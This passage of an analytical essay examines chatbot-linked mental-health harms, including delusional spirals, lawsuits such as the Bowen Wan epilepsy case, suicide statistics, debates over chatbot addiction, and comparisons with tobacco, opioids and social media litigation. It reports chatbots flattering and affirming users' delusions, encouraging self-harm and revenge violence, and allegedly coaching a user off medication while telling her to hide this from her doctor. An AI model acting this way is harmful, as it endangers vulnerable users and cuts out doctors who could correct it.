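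Some plaintiffs say they were already ill. A Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. If he is right, a chatbot can seriously harm someone whose illness it did not cause.

### How a delusional spiral might work

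Researchers have proposed that a user and a chatbot can reinforce each other's mistakes. *Technological folie à deux*, named after the psychiatric term for a delusion shared by two people, attributes this risk to human biases combined with chatbot behaviors such as sycophancy and role-play. It suggests that people who are isolated or have trouble testing their beliefs against reality may be especially vulnerable.

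Suppose a man who has hardly slept tells a chatbot that he may have found a pattern in prime numbers that could break the encryption banks use. The chatbot calls this a remarkable insight and lists some consequences for the banks. He then asks whether the banks would try to stop him. His question assumes the discovery is real, and the chatbot answers on the same assumption. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after a hundred messages that treat the discovery as real, the next one is more likely to do the same. If the chatbot remembers past conversations, it may bring up the discovery in a new one the next morning, which he could take as further confirmation.

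His confidence could grow quickly. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that he is right, or odds of 1 to 99. He treats each endorsement as an independent opinion from an expert who is twice as likely to endorse a real discovery as a mistaken one, so each endorsement doubles the odds. After seven, the odds are 128 to 99, or a 56% chance. After ten, the chance is about 91%. But if the chatbot would have endorsed the idea whether or not it was true, its endorsements are not evidence, and he should still put the chance at 1%.

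This explains how someone could reason their way into a false belief, but not why they would keep believing it after seeing good evidence against it. Illness, lack of sleep or the difficulty of admitting a mistake might explain that. The process is probably more gradual than in the example. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, usually without a single tipping point.

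### Evidence from chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore, Anthis and colleagues looked for these patterns in 391,562 messages from 19 people. Each participant had reported being psychologically harmed by chatbots, or a relative had reported it for them. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o. The team used a language model to label the messages, and its labels matched the researchers' majority verdict on 77.9% of a sample.

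In the logs, chatbots often affirmed and elaborated on what users said. They attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their own messages. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages. In these exchanges the chatbot followed the user's lead, as the proposed mechanism predicts.

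Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may have kept people talking, or the most absorbed users may have been more likely both to express love and to keep talking.

The researchers checked by hand every message labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages, and chatbots discouraged violence in only 16.7% of them. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, 17% in one passage and 33.3% in others. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect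 her first and then take revenge if he still wanted to.

These percentages don't apply to ordinary users. The researchers recruited people who had been harmed, partly through a support group, and excluded logs with no sign of delusions. They also had no comparison group, so they can't show that chatbots behaved differently with these users than with others. For example, they counted summarising what the user had said as a mark of sycophancy, although good listeners also do this, and found it in 36.3% of the chatbots' messages.

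### Illness as the original cause

Delusions may also come first and lead people to chatbots. Mania often brings sleeplessness, rapid speech and grand ideas, so someone at the start of a manic episode might write to a chatbot all night about a great discovery. The log would look like a spiral even if the replies had made no difference. People have long built new technology into their delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires connected to the bed.

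Unlike that machine, though, a chatbot can reply to a person, agree with their delusion and add to it. Both explanations can therefore be true, since illness might start a delusion and a chatbot might strengthen or prolong it. Health records provide some evidence of this. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark, and colleagues searched thousands of psychiatric patients' records for mentions of chatbots. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that they found instances of chatbots reinforcing false beliefs, encouraging self-harm and making eating disorders worse. According to Moore and colleagues, a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 patients.

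The 38 could be an undercount, because many patients never mention chatbots and many doctors don't ask. But a doctor's note that someone got worse while using a chatbot doesn't show that the chatbot was the reason. Because the patients were already receiving psychiatric care, the study is better suited to finding illnesses that chatbots made worse than illnesses they caused.

A company could help separate the explanations by randomly giving some users a version that gently questions implausible beliefs, then comparing how those beliefs develop in each group. If illness alone were responsible, the questioning should make little difference.

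### Dangerous advice

Bad advice from a chatbot can also hurt someone who is neither suicidal nor deluded. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic if eaten regularly. Three months later he arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he soon began to hallucinate. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, when the normal range is about 1 to 7. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

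The doctors never saw his conversation, so nobody knows exactly what ChatGPT told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered but gave no specific health warning and didn't ask why they wanted to know. The man may have read an answer about cleaning products and applied it to food. Under OpenAI's terms, its services are not meant for diagnosing or treating illness, but a user who thinks he is asking about nutrition might not realise this applies to him.

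His paranoia came from the bromide, not from any flattery by the chatbot. Without the blood test, his doctors might have mistaken him for another user whom a chatbot had talked into psychosis.

Bowen Wan's case is much better documented. Wan, a 31-year-old in Seattle with severe epilepsy, sent ChatGPT an average of more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026). She was lonely and was losing her job at Amazon. She wanted to be more fluent in job interviews and worried that lamotrigine, the drug that controlled her seizures, was affecting her speech.

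Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) gives their account. They say that on 16 January GPT-4o began guiding her through a plan to cut her daily dose of the epilepsy drug from 400 milligrams to zero in about 25 days. They also say that it advised her, before a medical appointment on 29 January, not to tell her doctor, and that it praised her decision to decline a blood test that would have measured the drug. She died on or about 12 February, a day before OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

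The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, in which an autopsy finds no other cause. The lamotrigine level in her blood was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, below the laboratory's range of 3 to 14, which supports the claim that she had cut her dose drastically. It is harder to show that the reduction killed her, because people who take their medication can also die this way. But doctors interviewed about the case called the plan unsafe and said it could trigger seizures, and the drug's official label warns that stopping it abruptly may make seizures more frequent.

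The most damaging allegation may be that ChatGPT advised Wan to keep the plan from her doctor, who could otherwise have stopped the reduction, supervised it or prescribed another drug. Her parents allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used an older version that is no longer available. No court has yet tested the parents' claims.

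### Heavy use in the worst cases

Wan's 200 messages a day fit a pattern in other reports. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, Chung and colleagues (2026) analysed 71 news articles about 36 cases of psychiatric harm linked to chatbots. According to *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, which summarises the study, the people involved often used chatbots every day, for hours at a time, or had become emotionally dependent on them. Some crises came after months of use and others within 48 hours.

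Journalists are much more likely to report a suicide than a week of poor sleep, so these cases are more severe than typical ones. Chung and colleagues say that news reports can't establish causation. Heavy use may be common among the reported cases because it is dangerous, because people in crisis write more, or because a long transcript gives a reporter more material.

A 2026 paper in *JMIR Mental Health* links extensive chatbot use to "severe negative outcomes", including addiction-like attachment, harmful advice, worsening symptoms and suicidal acts. Dupré (2026) covered the paper in *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions*, under a headline saying that chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm. But the paper draws on existing research, so it doesn't independently confirm the cases it discusses. It also cites possible benefits, such as short-term relief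 from loneliness. Maurich Novelli and colleagues distinguish mechanisms of harm that have direct evidence from those that researchers have only proposed.

### Why cases can't show a change in the suicide rate

Some chatbot users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. Suppose a company has 100 million users, and they die by suicide at a rate of 14 per 100,000 a year, roughly the rate in the United States:

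100,000,000 × 14 / 100,000 = 14,000 deaths a year

If a tenth of those people had told the chatbot about their distress, there would be 1,400 transcripts of such conversations every year, and many would contain a reply that looks terrible in hindsight. The real number depends on who the users are, since suicide rates differ by age, sex and country, but it would be large for any product this popular.

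If the chatbot raised the rate by 1%, 140 more people would die each year, but the increase would be hard to detect because chance alone often moves the yearly total by 100 or more. If it lowered the rate by 1%, the 140 people it saved each year wouldn't appear in any lawsuit, and some might not know that it had saved them. A chatbot could also contribute to some deaths while preventing a larger or smaller number of others.

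The 33 coordinated suits are a poor measure of the size of the problem and could overstate or understate it. Some concern injuries other than suicide, and lawyers can bring a case only if someone finds the conversations and decides to sue.

Transcripts are much better evidence about a single death. They can show whether a chatbot gave someone a plan, spoke badly of a source of help or told them to keep a secret from a doctor, and sometimes whether the person did what it suggested. If the quotations from Wan's conversations are accurate, ChatGPT contributed to her decision to stop her medication, whatever its effect on other users. It is harder to know what someone would have done without the chatbot, especially someone like Adam Raine, who said he had had suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

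Researchers would need to compare very large groups to find out whether chatbots change the suicide rate. A company could introduce a new safeguard for a random half of its users and, with users' consent, link its records to health and death records. A group of a million people would have about 140 suicides a year, so a 10% reduction would mean only 14 fewer, which could easily be chance. Detecting that reduction reliably within a year would take more than 10 million people in each group. Smaller trials could measure more common outcomes, such as visits to an emergency department after self-harm.

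## Is heavy use an addiction?

Many people in the worst reported cases talked to a chatbot for hours every day, and some users call themselves addicts. Neither of the two main manuals for diagnosing mental illness lists a chatbot addiction. Some users seem unable to stop even though chatting harms them, which is central to most definitions of addiction. There is much less evidence of craving, tolerance or withdrawal, and high estimates of addiction come from questionnaires that can classify people as addicted when they are only enthusiastic.

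The idea that heavy use could be an addiction emerged soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency*, Garcia (2024) discussed a proposed "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder", in which someone depends excessively on ChatGPT for company, decisions and emotional support. Garcia described the concern as speculative.

### What the manuals require

The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, has 11 criteria for substance use disorder. People qualify for the diagnosis if they meet at least two within a year and their use causes significant impairment or distress. The disorder is mild if they meet two or three criteria, moderate if they meet four or five, and severe if they meet six or more.

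The World Health Organization's manual, ICD-11, has only three criteria for gaming disorder, but a person must meet all of them. Gaming must also seriously impair the person's life, normally for at least 12 months. The table groups the criteria from both manuals under six headings.

| Sign | DSM-5, substance use disorder | ICD-11, gaming disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Using more than intended; failing to cut down | Required |
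| Craving | Strong urges to use | Not required |
| Tolerance | Needing more for the same effect | Not required |
| Withdrawal | Symptoms after stopping or cutting down | Not required |
| Displacement | Spending a great deal of time on it; giving up other activities | Required: gaming takes priority over other interests and daily activities |
| Use despite harm | Neglecting duties; continuing despite social problems, danger or illness | Required |

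Psychiatrists already accept that someone can be addicted without taking a drug. Both major diagnostic manuals recognise gambling disorder, though the current revision of DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research, as Vasiliu explains in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026).

### The evidence for each sign

The best evidence that people lose control of their chatbot use comes from their own accounts. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described themselves as addicted. They reported that their use conflicted with the rest of their lives and that they relapsed after trying to stop. Some were absorbed in roleplay, some in a relationship with a companion, and others in endlessly seeking information. According to UBC's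 *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the researchers think part of the attraction is that a chatbot can grant almost any request instantly.

These accounts are good evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is, because people who stop easily have little reason to write about it. Most people who try a companion app can probably stop, as most of those paid to use Replika in Guingrich and Graziano's trial apparently did. A stronger test would be to ask committed users to cut down and record how many succeed.

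Evidence of craving is weaker. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study in which AI tools were more reinforcing than money for young adults in Bogotá under certain conditions. But a student with an essay due might sensibly prefer an hour with ChatGPT to a small payment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some participants came to want a chatbot more while liking it less, although much of this pattern could be noise. Researchers could measure craving more directly by asking users several times a day whether they feel an urge to chat and whether they can resist it.

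Tolerance has the least support. In Folk and Dunn's year-long study, people's social use of chatbots didn't become more frequent, and among the heavy ChatGPT voice users studied by Phang and colleagues, emotional cues mostly stayed level or declined. Someone who chats more each month may just have found more uses for the chatbot. To demonstrate tolerance, researchers would have to show that the same conversation brings less relief than it used to and that the user chats longer to compensate.

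Some users are clearly distressed when they lose a chatbot companion, but this may not be withdrawal. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* points out that it may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support, and may include grief. *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) is less cautious. It describes ChatGPT users who were angry about a new version as people in withdrawal who "needed their fix", although they could still chat with the new version.

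In the experiment where people gave up AI, they became less lonely on average. This doesn't suggest that stopping is an ordeal for most users, though it could be for a few. Drug withdrawal usually begins soon after the last dose and eases over days or weeks. Daily records of sleep, anxiety and urges could show whether heavy users go through anything similar when they stop.

Displacement is easier to find, at least in a mild form. De Freitas cites a 2025 survey in which a third of teenagers had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation. One such conversation was enough to count, and some teenagers may have raised subjects they wouldn't have discussed with a person. ICD-11's standard for gaming disorder is much stricter, because gaming has to take priority over the rest of the person's life. The Replika user who ended up in bed chatting when she had meant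 to see people comes closer to that standard, but the year-long studies found only very small average effects. Repeated records of how people spend their days would show what they give up as their chatbot use increases.

Several studies link compulsive use to harm, but the harm may have come first. Among 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam, those who used it more compulsively had more anxiety, burnout and disturbed sleep, Vasiliu reports. But when another team surveyed Chinese adolescents twice, a semester apart, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, while dependence didn't predict either one later. Using AI to escape bad feelings or to find company helped explain the link, but using it for fun or for tasks didn't.

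Heavy use could be a disorder resembling gaming disorder despite the weak evidence for craving, tolerance and withdrawal, because ICD-11 doesn't require any of them to diagnose gaming disorder. Researchers would need to show that loss of control, displacement of other activities and harm occur together in the same people, persist for about a year, and aren't just symptoms of another illness. Vasiliu notes that psychiatrists often can't make this last distinction even for internet use in general.

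### Three hours a day, or forty minutes

Suppose a retired man talks to a companion app for three hours a day. He looks forward to the conversations, they cheer him up, and they last longer than they did last year. He would hate to lose the app. But he sleeps well, plays cards with friends twice a week, and easily puts the phone away when his daughter visits.

A younger woman chats for only forty minutes a day, in short bursts. She has several of these chats between two and four in the morning, when she wakes to check whether her character has written and then can't get back to sleep. She has others during dinner with friends, who have stopped inviting her. She feels relieved whenever she deletes the app, but has reinstalled it six times.

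If the criteria for gaming disorder applied to chatbots, the man would meet none of the three. The woman would probably meet all of them if this had gone on for a year. By the DSM-5 criteria for drugs, he might meet two, since he spends a lot of time chatting and may have developed some tolerance. He would still not have a disorder, because his use causes no significant impairment or distress. She would meet at least four, since she has failed to stop, given up time with friends, continued despite the trouble it causes with them, and continued despite losing sleep.

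Time alone therefore can't show whether someone is addicted. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that the same amount of use can mean casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central way of managing distress. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* separates frequent use from dependence, which requires impaired control or harm. Time is still worth asking about, because three hours of use leave less of the day for other things and because people who score higher on one scale of problematic ChatGPT use tend to spend longer using it.

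A real case suggests that the content of the conversations can matter. Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who created five virtual lovers in ChatGPT, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two characters who resembled caring sisters, and excluded romance. He improved over the next ten days. He is only one patient and might have improved anyway, but he apparently got better without giving up chatbots.

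### Addiction by construction

Researchers usually measure chatbot addiction with questionnaires, which can produce high rates. Vasiliu cites a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 32.7% showed addictive patterns of use. In the study of Chinese adolescents, 17.1% were dependent on AI at first and 24.2% a semester later.

Some of that increase could be due to students dropping out. The first survey had 5,057 participants, of whom about 867 counted as dependent, and the second had 3,843. If every dependent student had stayed, the rate would have risen to 22.6% without anyone becoming dependent. That is an extreme case, but because dropout can raise the rate, the two percentages alone don't establish that dependence was spreading quickly.

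All these rates are more than 100 times OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. The studies covered different people and measured different things, so their results don't disprove each other. Still, such a large gap suggests that the questionnaires often detect something milder than what OpenAI was looking for.

One reason is how researchers write the questions. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found scales adapted from research on smartphones, social media, computers and even fast food. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, counted at least four ChatGPT addiction scales modelled on the criteria for substance use disorder.

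A survey can't test whether heavy chatbot use resembles drug addiction if the researcher assumed that it does when writing the questions. Suppose a researcher turns six signs of drug addiction into questions about chatbots. People who use chatbots a lot tend to agree with several of them, so the answers correlate. The researcher takes this as evidence that the scale measures a single condition, chooses a cut-off, and reports that a certain percentage of users are addicted. Someone could replace "a chatbot" with "my best friend" in the same questions and find that many people think about their best friend often, feel better after talking to them and would be upset to lose them.

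The cut-off score can make this worse. In the next table, the retired man and the younger woman answer six questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The questions cover the same topics as a real six-question scale that Vasiliu describes, but the answers and the rule that 18 points or more means addiction are invented.

| Topic of the question | Man, three hours a day | Woman, forty minutes a day |
|---|---|---|
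| Thinking about the chatbot | 4 | 3 |
| Using it to improve a bad mood | 4 | 2 |
| Needing more of it than before | 4 | 1 |
| Discomfort without it | 4 | 1 |
| Loss of control | 1 | 5 |
| Harm to daily life | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 18 | 17 |

The total score classifies the man as addicted but not the woman, although she is the one who needs help, because it counts enjoying a chatbot the same as being harmed by it. Requiring high scores for both loss of control and harm would classify these two people correctly, but a questionnaire still couldn't show whether the chatbot had caused the harm.

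Some questions have even less to do with addiction. One scale that Dagnino and colleagues examined includes "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information", and someone may agree with that only because they find ChatGPT useful. The same scale also has items on whether ChatGPT is like an intimate friend and whether it is hard to stop using, so people can reach the same score for different reasons. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that such measures may confuse emotional dependence with relying on a tool to get things done.

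Of 15 studies that set out to examine addiction or compulsive use, only seven used questions that Dagnino and colleagues could classify as measuring it. The others measured practical reliance, emotional attachment or an unclear mixture. More than half of all 37 studies surveyed college or university students, many of whom need chatbots mainly for coursework. The scales may still help to compare people within a study, for example to see whether those with higher scores sleep worse, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many people are addicted.

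### Whether to make it a disorder

Vasiliu, who reviewed 48 articles, concludes that there isn't yet enough evidence to make problematic chatbot use a diagnosis. Some people may still be addicted, but researchers haven't yet shown that this is a distinct disorder. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, a systematic review of what happens when people lose an AI companion, also finds that research hasn't established emotional dependence on one as a clinical disorder.

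People can be attached to a chatbot without being addicted to it. Most people are attached to their partners and would suffer without them, and that isn't usually considered an illness. De Freitas argues that users of companion apps show all four of the usual signs of attachment. They stay close to the companion, suffer when separated from it, turn to it for comfort, and draw on it for the confidence to do other things. As an example of the first sign, some Replika users in an interview study kept the app open while they worked. He concedes that the evidence for the fourth sign is the most tentative. Much of his evidence for the different signs also comes from separate studies, so it doesn't show that the same people had all four.

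Others favour an addiction framework. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* proposes treating intensive chatbot use as a possible behavioural addiction that could interact with a person's vulnerability to psychosis, without any drug involved. Psychiatrists also say they are seeing more kinds of compulsive behaviour. At the American Psychiatric Association's 2026 meeting, Hector Colon-Rivera discussed reliance on AI alongside gaming and gambling, according to Psychiatric Times' *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (2026).

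Vasiliu takes a middle position, suggesting that doctors look for four signs but not proposing a new disorder. The signs are loss of control, damage to daily life, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and continued use despite knowing the consequences. Three of the four resemble the existing criteria for gaming disorder. Emotional reliance is a weaker sign, because it includes using a chatbot to cope with distress, which may help.

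Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues object that researchers are turning an ordinary habit into an illness. They argue that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, and that a behaviour should count as addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning. They think research on chatbots has not provided that evidence, and warn that the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation. The retired man might give up something he enjoys because he scored as addicted on a questionnaire. A depressed person might be treated for chatbot addiction instead of depression.

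This is a good argument against counting every enthusiastic user as a patient, but a weaker one against helping people who can't stop. A diagnosis could make treatment easier to get and give researchers a shared definition, but doctors don't need one to ask about chatbots. A Psychiatric Times article compares chatbots to drugs throughout, yet calls it "far too early" for new diagnoses. It recommends that doctors ask about chatbot use whenever a patient's symptoms appear or get worse. Experts writing in the BMJ also want clinicians to ask about compulsive use and dependence, according to BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds with entities*. The man with five virtual lovers got help without an official diagnosis of chatbot addiction. If ChatGPT did advise Bowen Wan to hide her medication plan from her doctor, that advice was dangerous whether or not she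 was addicted.

Addiction may also be the wrong model for some of the people who need help. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* proposes the term "AI attachment dysregulation" for people who can't adapt when their relationship with one particular AI changes or ends, even if an equally capable one is available. The editorial presents this as a hypothesis, not an established syndrome. To test it, researchers could measure people's attachment, general dependence on AI and ability to adapt before a companion changes, then follow them for several months. The new term would be useful if inability to adapt predicted lasting distress better than the other two measures. Otherwise, doctors could describe the same people as grieving or dependent.

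## The comparison with tobacco and opioids

American law put warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and kept cigarette advertising off television from 1971, but tobacco dependence entered the American Psychiatric Association's manual only in 1980. Governments could likewise restrict chatbots before psychiatrists agree on whether people get addicted to them. The argument for doing so has four premises:

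1. Some users become dependent on chatbots.
2. Heavy use causes serious harm.
3. The makers know this and design for it.
4. Users can't protect themselves.

The conclusion is that governments should control chatbots with the tools they use for addictive goods. Even if all four premises are true, the choice of tools depends on which addictive good chatbots resemble, because governments control cigarettes and morphine very differently.

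The law professor Gaia Bernstein makes the most detailed case in *From Bans to Recalls* (2026), which compares companion chatbots with drugs and medical devices, whose makers must show that their products are safe before selling them. In TechRadar's *Regulation by litigation is often overlooked as a regulatory tool*, Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem says that AI friends could become as addictive as drugs. She suggests that courts may eventually treat emotional dependence as a product defect. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) compares the lawsuits against AI companies with those against cigarette makers.

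Critics, including Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues, see these worries as another panic about new technology. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that many bills copy measures that didn't work for social media, such as age checks and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms.

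### Two very different drugs

Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, according to the World Health Organization (WHO), including about 1.6 million non-smokers who breathe other people's smoke. It kills up to half of the users who don't quit. In a 2018 analysis of surveys, Birge and colleagues found that about two-thirds of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a time. Smokers enjoy cigarettes, but much of the relief they feel is relief from nicotine withdrawal. Because smoking has so little benefit, governments try to get as many people as possible to stop or never start.

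Opioids relieve severe pain, but they also slow breathing, so an overdose can kill within hours. Opioids were involved in roughly 55,000 US overdose deaths in 2024, about a third fewer than the year before. Most of those deaths involved illegally made fentanyl. About 8–12% of patients who take prescribed opioids for chronic pain become addicted, according to a 2015 review by Vowles and colleagues. Governments want patients to have these drugs, so they make doctors responsible for who gets them and how much.

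Nobody has comparable figures for chatbots. No one has estimated how many deaths they cause or prevent each year, what share of people who try one become dependent, or how the risk rises with hours of use. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress and the number of lawsuits don't provide these figures. Two months before OpenAI published its estimates, Psychiatric Times (2025) complained that the companies did not monitor harmful effects carefully or report them openly.

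### Dependence and harm

Some people who call themselves addicted to chatbots have tried to stop and relapsed, so the first premise is probably true of at least a few users. Chatbots deliver no drug, but people can become addicted to gambling without one. A bigger problem for the comparison is that chatbots seem to hook a much smaller share of their users. Most people whom researchers paid to try Replika apparently stopped when the trial ended, which is very unlike what happens with cigarettes. A low rate could still add up to many people, but it favours helping those who struggle over discouraging everyone from using chatbots.

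Bernstein connects chatbots with smoking through loneliness. She cites the US Surgeon General's estimate that lacking social connection is about as harmful as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That estimate covers loneliness from any cause, so it would apply to chatbots only if they made people much lonelier, and the year-long studies found small effects at most. Bernstein also notes that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 150 minutes a day with friends in person in 2003 but only 35 in 2024. But the figure had already fallen to about 40 minutes in 2020, during the pandemic and two years before ChatGPT and Character.AI appeared.

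Individual cases, like Bowen Wan's, are better evidence of serious harm. Even if such cases are rare among hundreds of millions of users, rarity alone isn't a reason to dismiss them, because regulators have withdrawn medicines that seriously injured fewer than one patient in 1,000. But regulators can usually estimate how often a medicine causes an injury and compare that with its benefits, and they can't yet do either for chatbots.

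### What the makers know

In 2006 an American federal judge found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and had manipulated nicotine levels to keep people addicted. In 2007 an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to misleadingly marketing the opioid as less addictive than other painkillers.

The public evidence against chatbot companies is weaker. It shows that some of them want people to get attached or to keep talking, but not that they have concealed research showing serious harm. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) reports that Character.AI advertised "AI that feels alive", and puts average use of the app at up to 93 minutes a day, 18 minutes more than TikTok. OpenAI released its most flattering version of GPT-4o because users had responded well to it, then withdrew it within days. The release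 is evidence that OpenAI wanted a popular product, but not that it knew the product would hurt people.

Bernstein reasonably replies that the market can produce harmful designs without any bad intentions. A company that makes its chatbot less absorbing may lose users to one that doesn't, so even a well-meaning company can't easily act alone. A rule that binds every company would remove this problem. What the makers knew therefore matters more for deciding who should pay damages than whether to have rules.

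### Whether users can protect themselves

Most adults can close an app, and in the experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann people seemed to take a chatbot's bias into account. But participants in the political experiments considered flattering chatbots unbiased, and it is hard for people to guard against flattery they don't notice. Someone who is becoming manic or psychotic may be unable to judge a chatbot's replies at all.

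Children have the strongest claim to protection. Bernstein points out that the brain regions that respond to social rewards develop quickly in adolescence, while those that control impulses don't mature until the mid-twenties. This is a reason for caution with teenagers, but the same reasoning would also justify restricting 24-year-olds, who can legally drink, gamble and marry.

### How the products differ

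| | Tobacco | Opioids | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical dependence | Yes, on nicotine | Yes | No |
| Dose and harm | Risk rises with amount and years | Overdose risk rises with dose | Small links with time spent; content also matters |
| Benefit | Little | Strong pain relief | Practical help, practice, short-term comfort |
| Harm to others | Second-hand smoke | Families of addicted users; shared or sold pills | Possible damage to relationships; alleged role in a killing |
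| Makers' knowledge | Court found decades of deception | Guilty plea over marketing | Little internal evidence made public |
| Changing the product | Hard, because burning tobacco makes toxic smoke | Hard, because pain relief and slowed breathing are closely linked | Often easy, sometimes within hours |

Chatbots resemble opioids more than tobacco in having real benefits. According to Psychiatric Times (2026), they can help older people with medication and appointments, and give people with social anxiety or autism a safe way to practise conversation. In the survey of students using Replika, which Bernstein also cites, 3% said the app had stopped their suicidal thoughts. A policy aimed only at reducing use would lose some of these benefits.

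Chatbots are also much easier to change than either drug, as the quick reversal of the GPT-4o update showed. Cigarette makers may never be able to make smoke safe, which is why tobacco policy concentrates on getting people to quit. With chatbots, fixing the product is a realistic alternative.

### Gambling, alcohol and snack food

Gambling is a closer comparison because it involves no drug and depends heavily on design. The WHO estimates that 1.2% of adults have a gambling disorder. It also estimates that people who gamble at harmful levels account for about 60% of gamblers' losses, and therefore for much of the industry's income.

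Whether a chatbot company profits from heavy use depends on how it charges. Someone who pays a flat $20 a month and sends 1,500 messages a week costs the company more in computing than someone who sends ten. A company that sells advertising or extra messages earns more when people keep talking. In one case, an AI boyfriend's sulking used up a woman's free messages. Regulators could ask each company what share of its revenue comes from its heaviest users.

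Alcohol also resembles chatbots in that many people use it with little trouble while a minority come to serious harm. Governments mostly tax it and set age limits instead of banning it. But the known harm from alcohol is greater than any yet shown from chatbots. The WHO attributes 2.6 million deaths in 2019 to alcohol.

Researchers who study loneliness often prefer to compare chatbots with food. According to Stanford HAI, Yutong Zhang, who worked on the Character.AI studies, calls AI companionship a "social snack". Elizabeth Dunn similarly compares chatbots to potato chips. The comparison fits the evidence that chatbots do relieve loneliness, but only briefly. It fits less well when people use a chatbot to rehearse a difficult conversation, because the chatbot then helps them connect with other people.

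### The social media trials

Social media is the closest legal comparison to chatbots. It involves no drug, many of its users are teenagers, and scientists still disagree about how much harm it does. Lawyers suing social media companies have borrowed from earlier cases. Jayne Conroy, who represented plaintiffs against opioid companies and now works on school districts' case against social media companies, told Education Week (2026) that addiction is the cornerstone of both.

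The first trial over social media addiction ended in Los Angeles on 25 March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as K.G.M., said she had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively from the age of six. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters among the features she blamed. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents in which executives discussed their products' addictive effects on children. The companies replied that there is no scientific proof that social media causes mental illness, according to The Public's Radio's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million*.

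The jurors did not have to decide whether Instagram is addictive. The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) asked them seven questions, and they answered yes to all of them:

- Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
- Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
- Did Meta know, or should it have known, that Instagram was likely to be dangerous to minors?
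- Should it have known that users wouldn't realise the danger?
- Did it fail to warn them adequately?
- Would a reasonable company have warned them?
- Was the failure to warn a substantial factor in harming her?

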